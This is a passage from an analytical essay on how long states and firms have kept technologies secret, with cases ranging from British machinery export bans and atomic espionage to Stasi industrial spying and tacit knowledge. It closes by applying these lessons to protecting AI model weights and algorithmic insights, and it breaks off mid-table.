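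The release probably still made a difference, because it gave companies with promising side projects good reason to assign them more staff and compute. Some of the followers may also have copied more directly, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. We can't tell from the release dates which of these explanations apply.

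## How long have states kept a technology to themselves?

States can close their ports, read people's letters and send them to prison to protect a technology, as well as using the methods firms use, such as good pay, signed agreements and lawsuits. Britain tried for more than a century to stop its skilled workers and machines from going abroad, and the United States guarded the atomic bomb with the tightest security it could devise. East Germany, by contrast, spied on Western companies for decades, and economists have used its secret police's records to estimate what the stolen information was worth.

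### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery exports

In 1719 Britain's Parliament passed *An act to prevent the inconveniencies arising from seducing artificers*. It set fines and prison for anyone who persuaded artificers, or skilled workers, to practise their trades abroad. A worker who stayed abroad after an official warning to come home could lose the right to own or inherit property in Britain. The law concentrated on people because there were few reliable manuals, so the easiest way to get a new process was to hire someone who had used it.

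Parliament kept adding to the list. A 1750 law, *An Act for the effectual punishing of persons convicted of seducing artificers*, also banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. Acts of 1774 and 1781 covered the new cotton machinery, and others soon followed for the metal trades. According to an official notice in The Gazette, a captain who knowingly let forbidden tools on board would forfeit £100, and the officer who seized the tools would keep half of what they sold for.

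But a customs officer could not easily tell a cotton spinner from a farm labourer. The government made emigrants swear to their occupations, and some lied. In a letter to his mother from Boston in January 1817, quoted in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), Samuel Mearbeck recalled arriving there with his cutlery tools. American customs officers asked how he had got out of England without swearing a false oath, and he quoted a poem to the effect that only the person who imposes an oath is responsible for it. They laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

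Samuel Slater, the most famous emigrant, carried no tools. He had served his apprenticeship at Belper in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had started the factory production of cotton thread. Slater memorised the machines and sailed for America in 1789, aged 21. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought spinning machines built by local mechanics but could not get them to work well enough. Slater replaced or rebuilt most of them, and they began spinning by water power in December 1790.

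Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill at Cromford in 1771, so the American lag was about 19 years. Slater matched that mill little more than a year after he arrived, though British spinners had advanced further by then. The German lag was shorter, at about 13 years. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a manufacturer, opened a mill near Düsseldorf in about 1784, at a place he named Cromford, with the help of a mechanic who knew the English machines.

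We can't credit all of those 13 or 19 years to the law. Jeremy's earlier study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that market forces and technical constraints also helped determine which machines Americans adopted and when. An American who could import cheap British cloth had less reason to build a mill, even if he knew how to spin by machine.

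Machines also left Britain illegally. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short blog summary of Jeremy's 1977 article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain's consul in Philadelphia was energetic, and once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them, but few consuls elsewhere consistently identified lawbreakers.

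Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824, after a select committee heard how badly it worked. It kept the ban on exporting textile machinery but let the Board of Trade license exceptions. The remaining policy made little sense, because a foreign manufacturer could now legally hire a British mechanic and could often get a licence to import British machine tools, which the mechanic could use to build the spinning machines that Britain refused to export. British machine makers also resented losing the business. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many industrialists opposed the bans partly because they would push other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament ended the machinery ban in 1843.

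Jeremy concluded that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. That seems right, but Britain kept its lead in cotton after it lost its secrets. Its mills still dominated the world's cotton trade in 1843, more than half a century after Brügelmann and Slater had copied Arkwright's machines. They had cheap coal, experienced workers, nearby machine makers and established customers, none of which Slater could take with him.

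### How the United States guarded the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Its director, General Leslie Groves, put the main sites in remote places and had officers censor the mail from the Los Alamos laboratory. He also divided the work into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own jobs required. Many of the workers who separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what it was for when they heard about Hiroshima. (The same compartments sometimes kept the project's own scientists from information they needed.)

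The Manhattan Project's security had serious gaps. Several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies and did not always cooperate. The project needed so many physicists so quickly that it could not turn away everyone with suspect politics, and it relied on the British government to vet the scientists Britain sent. Groves also worried a good deal about Congress, and some of the secrecy served to keep politicians from asking about the project's enormous cost.

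Secrecy itself could reveal that a project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in a library that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases a bomb's energy. He correctly concluded that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin. His letter was not the first warning, because Soviet intelligence had already heard of the British work from its agents.

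### What Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on

There were two bomb designs, which helps explain why their information was valuable. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to make a critical mass, enough material to sustain a chain reaction. The design is simple, but uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

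The other design uses plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. This plutonium sets off its own chain reaction so readily that a gun couldn't bring the pieces together fast enough. The reaction would blow them apart before much of the material had reacted. In an implosion bomb, explosives around a ball of plutonium go off together and squeeze it inwards. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but its designers had to shape and time the explosives with great precision.

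Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, worked on implosion at Los Alamos from August 1944. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist at Los Alamos, had contacted Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in late 1944 and described implosion too. Both men also passed on information about separating uranium.

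Neither knew that the other was spying. This helped the Soviet Union, whose intelligence chiefs feared that the Americans might be feeding them false designs, because two accounts that agreed were much more believable than one. The Soviet scientists needed reliable designs too, since they feared execution if their first test failed.

Other agents supplied plans for the Oak Ridge plant, part of a bomb's triggering mechanism, and a tiny sample of uranium-235. By one count, Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of technical material, and much of it concerned the factories.

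### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 11 August 1945, five days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project. The Smyth Report explained the physics and described the main ways of separating uranium and making plutonium. It left out implosion and many engineering details.

Groves supported publication because a single report would define what the project's workers could and couldn't discuss. Tens of thousands of them were about to go home, and journalists were already asking them questions. Officials also thought that a democratic public ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union could easily find out most of what the report contained.

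In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin argued that the report helped the Soviet programme considerably. It showed how large the American effort had been and which methods had worked, and served as a textbook for thousands of Soviet engineers who had never worked with uranium. Secret intelligence was less useful for this because the authorities let only a few people see it. Gordin thought that those who criticised Groves for publishing were more right than wrong, though neither side of that dispute knew at the time how much spies had taken.

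The first printing mentioned that a by-product of fission could "poison" a reactor by absorbing enough neutrons to shut it down. The later commercial edition dropped the remark, but the Russian translation kept it. Soviet readers had evidently compared the two versions, and the deletion alerted them to a problem that had badly surprised the American engineers.

### How much time did spying save?

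The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Groves had expected a Soviet bomb to take up to 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who didn't know about Fuchs or Hall, had guessed about five or six. Even in July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

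The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Stalin wanted the fastest and most reliable route, so the programme put its own ideas aside. But historians disagree about how much sooner this made the bomb ready:

- A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months.
- David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without espionage the first bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952, a saving of roughly two to three years.
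- Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical that spying saved much time, because he thinks that the programme's main difficulty was getting enough uranium.

In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy of the American bomb it had tested in 1949. This suggests that its scientists could have built a bomb without the stolen design at most about two years later than they did. But by 1951 they had learned a great deal from building the copy, so they might have taken longer without it.

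The steps before the test support Wellerstein's doubts. The programme needed a reactor to prove that a chain reaction would work, then a much larger one to produce plutonium.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years 1 month |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 8 months |
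| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took a little over two and a half years to get from their first reactor to the bomb. The Soviet Union had the stolen American design and was still no quicker, which suggests that the design wasn't the main obstacle. It had to wait for its plutonium reactor, which broke down repeatedly after it started up. Without the stolen information, the Soviet Union might have fallen further behind at each step, since the war had wrecked much of its industry and spies had also helped it choose plutonium and design its reactors.

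The Soviet Union was short of uranium because it had found little of its own, and the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore. In 1945 a Soviet team searching defeated Germany discovered about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, reportedly said that this had saved about a year on the plutonium reactor. This one find may therefore have saved nearly as much time as all the spying did, by the low estimates. The Soviet Union then opened mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, many of them using forced labour.

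Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union get around Western control of uranium by handing over the implosion design for a plutonium bomb. Low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Espionage may therefore have mattered most because it saved material.

The Soviet Union was slow to copy the atomic bomb compared with Mansfield's industrial imitators, who on average took about 70% as long as the innovators. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its official start in August 1942. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and took four years, even though the Soviets had the design and knew that a bomb would work.

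### East Germany's stolen technology

Western governments embargoed exports of advanced technology to communist countries through most of the Cold War. East Germany got around the embargo partly by recruiting engineers, scientists and businessmen in the West as informants. The foreign branch of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recorded each item the informants sent in a database, with its date, source and some keywords. The database survived the regime's collapse by luck.

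*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the Stasi's records to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry. An earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and method at length. The Stasi logged 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. The researchers matched 151,627 items to 16 industries by keyword, and about two-thirds of these concerned computers and electronics.

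For each industry they measured total factor productivity, which is how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They then asked whether the gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries for which the Stasi had recently received more information. In simplified form, their equation is

change in gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (starting gap) + industry and year effects

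The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The equation relates the change in this gap over three years to the items that arrived in the previous three. The patent gap is a proxy for differences in ordinary research, and the starting gap accounts for the tendency of industries further behind to catch up faster. The last terms remove constant differences between industries and shocks that hit all industries in the same year.

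If spying helped, ρ should be negative. The draft's estimate was −0.049, which means that in an industry with one standard deviation more stolen information (1.4 items per million euros of output), the gap narrowed by about 7 percentage points more over the next three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary by a Washington think tank, gives the published estimate as 7.3 points.

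The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To check this in the draft, Glitz and Meyersson used only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970. Separately, they used the losses of information when productive informants stopped reporting, often for reasons outside the Stasi's control. Both methods gave larger estimates than the main one, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also looked at 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's information, and its spying did not predict any significant narrowing of their productivity gaps with West Germany.

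According to the published study, without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15% in East German productivity from spying. The draft's estimate works out at only about 6% lower, so the estimated effect roughly doubled between versions, and we should treat its exact size with caution.

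Both figures are small compared with the productivity gap between East and West Germany. In the draft's data, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989. Taking away the 13.3% would leave it at about 30%. In computers and electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its effort, East Germany fell from about 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989. By the draft's estimate, it would have fallen to 15% without spying. East Germany was copying an industry that kept advancing, so spying mostly limited how far it fell behind.

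A few items seem to have produced most of the benefit. The Stasi's evaluators graded about 40% of the material and put only 2.8% of that in the top class, but these items had by far the largest estimated effect per item. But the grades were not very reliable, since items in the low-value group also appeared to help more than average ones. The stolen information helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because engineers there could make better use of it.

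Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the draft, one standard deviation more information was associated with a fall in patenting of roughly half the average rate. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and this result is statistically weaker than the one for productivity, but it makes sense because a manager who could ask the Stasi for a design had less reason to pay a laboratory to invent one.

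In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several pieces of the technology in 1988. East Germany made prototypes but never mass-produced the chip. In remarks reprinted by OODA Loop, Meyersson described espionage as a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

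### Other technology races, and the cases that lists leave out

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed when countries first achieved several strategically important technologies, to judge how far ahead of its rivals a leading AI project might be. The table below gives the lag between the first and second country for five of these technologies, calculated from the dates of the events.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
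|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

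The shortest lags depend on what we count as catching up. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. It had tested an earlier device in August 1953, but that one got only a small part of its energy from fusion. In spaceflight, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. An American flew three weeks later but did not reach orbit, and the first American to do so followed in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

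All five rows also involve the same two countries. Both had huge research establishments and were willing to spend huge sums to avoid falling behind the other. In rocketry they worked on similar projects at the same time, so the four-month gap between their first satellites doesn't measure how fast secrets leak. Other countries took much longer. China became the third country to launch a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the first two.

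A list of lags also leaves out any technology that nobody has matched, because its lag has no end date. Suppose that rivals match five out of ten technologies within four years, and the other five remain unmatched after 40. If we average only the five matched cases, we get four years or less and wrongly conclude that leads are always short. The unmatched cases belong in the calculation too, even though we know only that their lags exceed 40 years.

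Some countries have been the only ones with a technology for decades or centuries. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country had done so by October 2026. The first US stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter in about 2017. China kept silk production from the Mediterranean world for many centuries, until two monks smuggled silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire in about 550. European potters took roughly a thousand years to reproduce Chinese porcelain. The factory at Meissen in Saxony succeeded around 1710. Its owner guarded the process closely, but defecting workers took it to Vienna within ten years.

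Secrecy cannot explain all of these long leads. NASA published a great deal about the Moon landings, but the Soviet Union abandoned its own attempt after repeated rocket failures, and for decades nobody else thought a landing worth the cost. Cases like this do not show that a state could have kept a determined rival out for 50 years. The silk monopoly is a better example of a lasting secret, although distance helped and making silk required living silkworms as well as knowledge.

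Successful secrets are also harder to find than failed ones, because a weapon that only one government knows about won't be on any list. Successful spies are hidden too. The public learned of Hall's role only in the mid-1990s, when the American government released decoded Soviet cables.

Finally, a first test is weak evidence of how much a country can use a technology. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, it had no others. The United States had about 170, along with the factories to make more, so it kept its lead in usable weapons for years after it lost its monopoly on the knowledge.

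## Why do some rivals fail to use what they obtain?

The Soviet bomb programme had a detailed description of the American design and still needed four years to build its copy. Other recipients of good information never get a copy to work. If such failures are common, Arrow's premise that knowledge costs little to pass on is wrong for much of technology, and a leader could keep most of its lead even if rivals obtained its documents.

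### Copying a laser from paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had managed more than about half that pressure. At high pressure, the electric discharge that powers a gas laser tends to collapse into a spark. The Canadians avoided this by using very short pulses and sending them across the laser instead of along it. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

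*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, traces how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

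Even a visit might not be enough. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

Written instructions failed partly because they left out things nobody had thought to mention. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor that has to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor there, but someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which would make the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

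Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

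Scientists withheld some of the information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins's result therefore reflects both knowledge that people could not write down and knowledge they preferred to keep to themselves. A spy with access to laboratory notebooks might obtain the second kind.

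Collins also warned that the case was not typical. He had chosen a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. The delays were also fairly short. Within 18 months of the first news, all seven laboratories had built the laser or were working on it. One British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. By the time Collins wrote up his study, two Canadian firms were selling the laser, and a British laboratory whose attempt had failed had bought one.

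Other skills have taken much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western scientists tried for years to repeat it and succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years after the Russians. Collins blamed at least part of the delay on missing tacit knowledge.

### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

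MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) extended this argument to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. The physics would remain in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original work.

The version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with how badly the first designers misjudged the task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at the same instant.

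MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Weapons designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy a test released. They used their judgement to decide when to distrust the programs. A newcomer took about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers. One of them had tried to put what he knew into a secret textbook but couldn't.

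This judgement could decay quickly. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some senior designers left and their younger colleagues came to trust the programs more. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads.

Weapons designers had reason to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge, because it supported the case many of them made against a permanent test ban. But MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny its role.

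The history of nuclear weapons programmes gives some evidence that obtaining a design or equipment is not enough. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American plutonium bomb. Britain still needed five years, and its bomb differed from the original. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China but needed several years to make the explosive system work. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but after about 15 years it had no bomb, partly because it lacked skilled people.

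Each of these cases has other explanations. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, for example, and almost every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more effort than the design. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better case to examine because it could use the national stock of material and read the files at Los Alamos. Its first two nuclear tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the bomb's tower standing. But Livermore was trying a new kind of design, so its failures do not show that the files were inadequate.

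MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged some evidence against their view. As far as they knew, every foreign programme's first test had worked. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than the Americans had, which suggests that tacit knowledge mattered less in that step. Later countries also knew that both bombs were possible, and they could learn related skills from civil nuclear power or making armour-piercing weapons. A crude bomb might need less skill than the ones these programmes set out to build.

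They compared tacit knowledge to friction, and that comparison fits the record better than the word "uninvented" does. Lack of skill delayed several programmes, but there is little evidence that it alone ever stopped a state that had the material and kept trying.

### What the receiver already knows

Some of Collins's laboratories needed fewer visits than others because they already had more of the relevant expertise. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues more generally that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects. The paper calls this ability absorptive capacity and defines it as recognising the value of new outside information, assimilating it and putting it to commercial use.

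Rivals may fail to use information because they don't recognize what it means, a reason that is easy to overlook. A chemist who reads that a competitor has changed suppliers may be able to tell which process it is using, while an accountant would not. A firm acquires this background knowledge mostly by doing its own research, and Cohen and Levinthal cited earlier findings that firms that do so make better use of outside information.

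Arrow expected spillovers to make firms spend less on research, because others would benefit from it. But if a firm has to do research to benefit from other people's, it has more reason to run a laboratory when there is more to learn from outside. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer recognises what it is missing.

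East Germany's experience fits this theory. Stolen information most helped the industries whose technology was already close to the West's, and industries that received more of it later patented less. If the drop in patents reflects a real decline in research, spying gradually weakened East Germany's ability to use what it stole.

### Are advanced weapons getting harder to copy?

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a rising country can catch up cheaply by copying the leader, which they call the advantage of backwardness. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this no longer holds for advanced weapons. As weapons became more complex, the way countries produce them changed, and a country now needs a much broader base of specialised industry to match the best ones. The paper argues that this requirement outweighs the help countries get from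 information spread by globalisation, better communications and cyber-espionage.

Gilli and Gilli compared Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by October 1909. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in about 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged that China was still struggling to equal the American aircraft.

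In 2007, China apparently downloaded a large amount of data on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums.

Jet engines show why such data may not be enough. The turbine blades in a fighter's engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because of internal cooling channels, heat-resistant coatings and careful casting. A drawing gives the shape of a blade, but a factory may need years of failed castings to learn how to make one that lasts. The J-20 entered service with Russian engines because the Chinese engine intended for it was not ready. China began fitting a different Chinese engine in about 2021, so the difficulty delayed its switch to domestic engines but did not prevent it.

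Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the article in the same journal later that year.

Two cases can't establish that complexity made the difference. Germany before 1914 was a leading industrial power with its own steelmakers, gunmakers and shipyards, while China in the 1990s was poor and had an outdated aircraft industry. China might have taken longer even if fighters had been no more complex than battleships. To test this, we would need to see an advanced industrial country try to copy a stealth fighter, but most of those countries are American allies that can buy the F-35.

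The Soviet Union managed to copy the American B-29 bomber, one of the most complex machines of its day. Three B-29s landed in Siberia in 1944 after missions against Japan, and the Soviet Union kept them. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was already developing a similar bomber, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, the government cancelled that project in June 1945 and ordered an exact copy of the B-29 instead. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and more than 270 were deployed by 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*.

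Nobody from Boeing, which had designed the B-29, helped the Soviets. Soviet factories made sheet metal in metric thicknesses that did not match the American ones, and they had to start making alloys new to the country. *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023), from the private history website Mike's Research, describes extensive re-engineering and reduced margins of strength. Yet the prototype weighed only 340 kilograms more than the original, a difference of less than 1%.

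The Tu-4 shows that a determined country can copy a very complex machine without meeting the people who made it. The Soviet Union had the complete aircraft, whereas China, as far as is publicly known, has had only data about American stealth fighters. The Soviet Union also had an experienced design bureau, and the Tu-4's engines were a Soviet design whose cylinders, according to Ingenium, resembled those of an American engine the country had made under licence. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict success in those circumstances.

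The copy also only matched an old aircraft. The B-29 had first flown in 1942, and Boeing's B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4.

### How far does this apply to AI?

People who expect knowledge to spread by itself usually base their case on working artefacts and the news that something is possible, while people who expect it to stay where it is usually base theirs on tacit knowledge. They disagree most about written knowledge, which was not enough to build a laser but contains more of what a rival needs in some fields than in others.

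An AI model is much easier to copy than a bomber. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that copying a computer program is far easier than writing one, but that there is no reason in principle why re-creating a skill should be easier than creating it the first time. Model weights are like the program, because whoever copies the file has exactly the numbers that make the original work and doesn't have to substitute materials or assemble parts. Running a large model cheaply takes some skill, but many organisations already run open-weight models that they could not have trained.

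Weights may carry some of the skill that used to travel only with people. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Language models have since learned from examples to do things nobody can fully explain in rules, such as judging whether a sentence sounds natural. A thief who copies the weights gets those abilities too. The more research models take over from engineers, the more of the engineers' skill a thief would get with the weights.

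But a copied model does not improve by itself. To train a better one, a developer has to choose data, rescue training runs that go wrong, and decide which results from small experiments will hold in a large model. The last decision resembles a weapons designer's judgement about when to trust a program. A full-scale training run is too expensive to repeat to settle every doubt, so people who have worked on many of them have an advantage. A company that stole weights but lacked such people and the compute for its own experiments would be like a Soviet Union that had Tu-4 bombers but no Tupolev to design their successors.

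This barrier is probably lower in AI than in weapons. Training code leaves out less than a circuit diagram does, because it contains the instructions the computers followed. It may still depend on data or hardware that the thief doesn't have, and it doesn't show why its developers chose one setting over another. But a small experiment can take only hours and produce a measurable result, so a competent team can rebuild much of the missing judgement faster than a weapons laboratory could.

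DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm when OpenAI released o1, and it followed ten weeks later. A company without that background could have read the same announcement and not known where to start. A lack of absorptive capacity therefore keeps many companies from competing, but a leader has little protection from its closest rivals, who already have the staff and experience to use what they learn.

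## What can be taken from an AI developer, and how hard is it to guard?

A leading AI developer's closest rivals already have the staff to use its secrets, so its lead depends partly on how well it guards them. The most valuable secrets are its model weights, which are files a thief can copy, and its algorithmic insights, which a rival can learn. Security that protects the weights well may do little to protect the insights. A rival can also imitate a model by asking it questions, without taking either.

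### A large file and a short conversation

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill about two terabytes, and this size makes them harder to steal. If the developer lets only 50 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief using that connection has to go unnoticed for 40 days to copy them all. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. A developer can also keep the weights on relatively few servers, because researchers and customers can use a model without having a copy of it.

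Some insights are large too, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. One of their examples is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which an engineer could explain at a party or let slip on the phone.

A short conversation can be enough to leak useful knowledge, because a competent listener can fill in what was left unsaid. For example, an engineer on a train might have a chart open showing that one training method clearly does better than another. A researcher from another company who sees it may already know how to run both methods, and would learn from the chart which one to choose.

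| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to terabytes | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Where they are | Mostly on servers | In code, documents, messages, on screens and in people's memories |
| Who needs them daily | The computers that run the model, but few people | Researchers, engineers and some managers |
| Signs of a theft | A large or unusual data transfer | Often none, if someone passed the insight on in conversation |
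| What a capable thief has at once | A working model | A method it still has to apply |
| What the thief has a year later | A year-old model | A method that may still improve each new model |

The last two rows have exceptions. Some insights concern what a developer does after the main training or how it runs a finished model. These can need few resources to apply, so a small team could quickly use them on an open-weight model. Other insights lose their value within weeks because someone else finds them or something better replaces them.

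Someone who steals a model's weights may also learn some of the methods that produced them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as the starting point for protecting such insights.

### How much are the insights worth?

The compute needed for a given performance is estimated to have halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods became 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as efficient each year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. They add that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 15-fold a year in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power.

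On these figures, a thief who steals weights and cannot improve them falls behind by a factor of 15 in effective compute over the next year. Stealing a year's worth of insights instead would let the thief get about three times as much out of its compute, including any it buys later.

The threefold figure is uncertain, though. The study behind it, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. It also measured the whole field's progress in a period when researchers published many of the main advances, including the transformer. One company's secrets are probably worth less than a year of the whole field's progress. But leading companies have published less in recent years, so more of what they learn is now secret and could be stolen.

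Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of what good methods can do. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks while using roughly a tenth of the compute and budget, at least partly because of algorithmic innovations. DeepSeek said the compute for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Better methods made each training run cheaper, but DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware to find and test them.

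### Five levels of security for weights

Discussions of how well developers guard their weights often use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
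| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million. An insider has less money but already has access |
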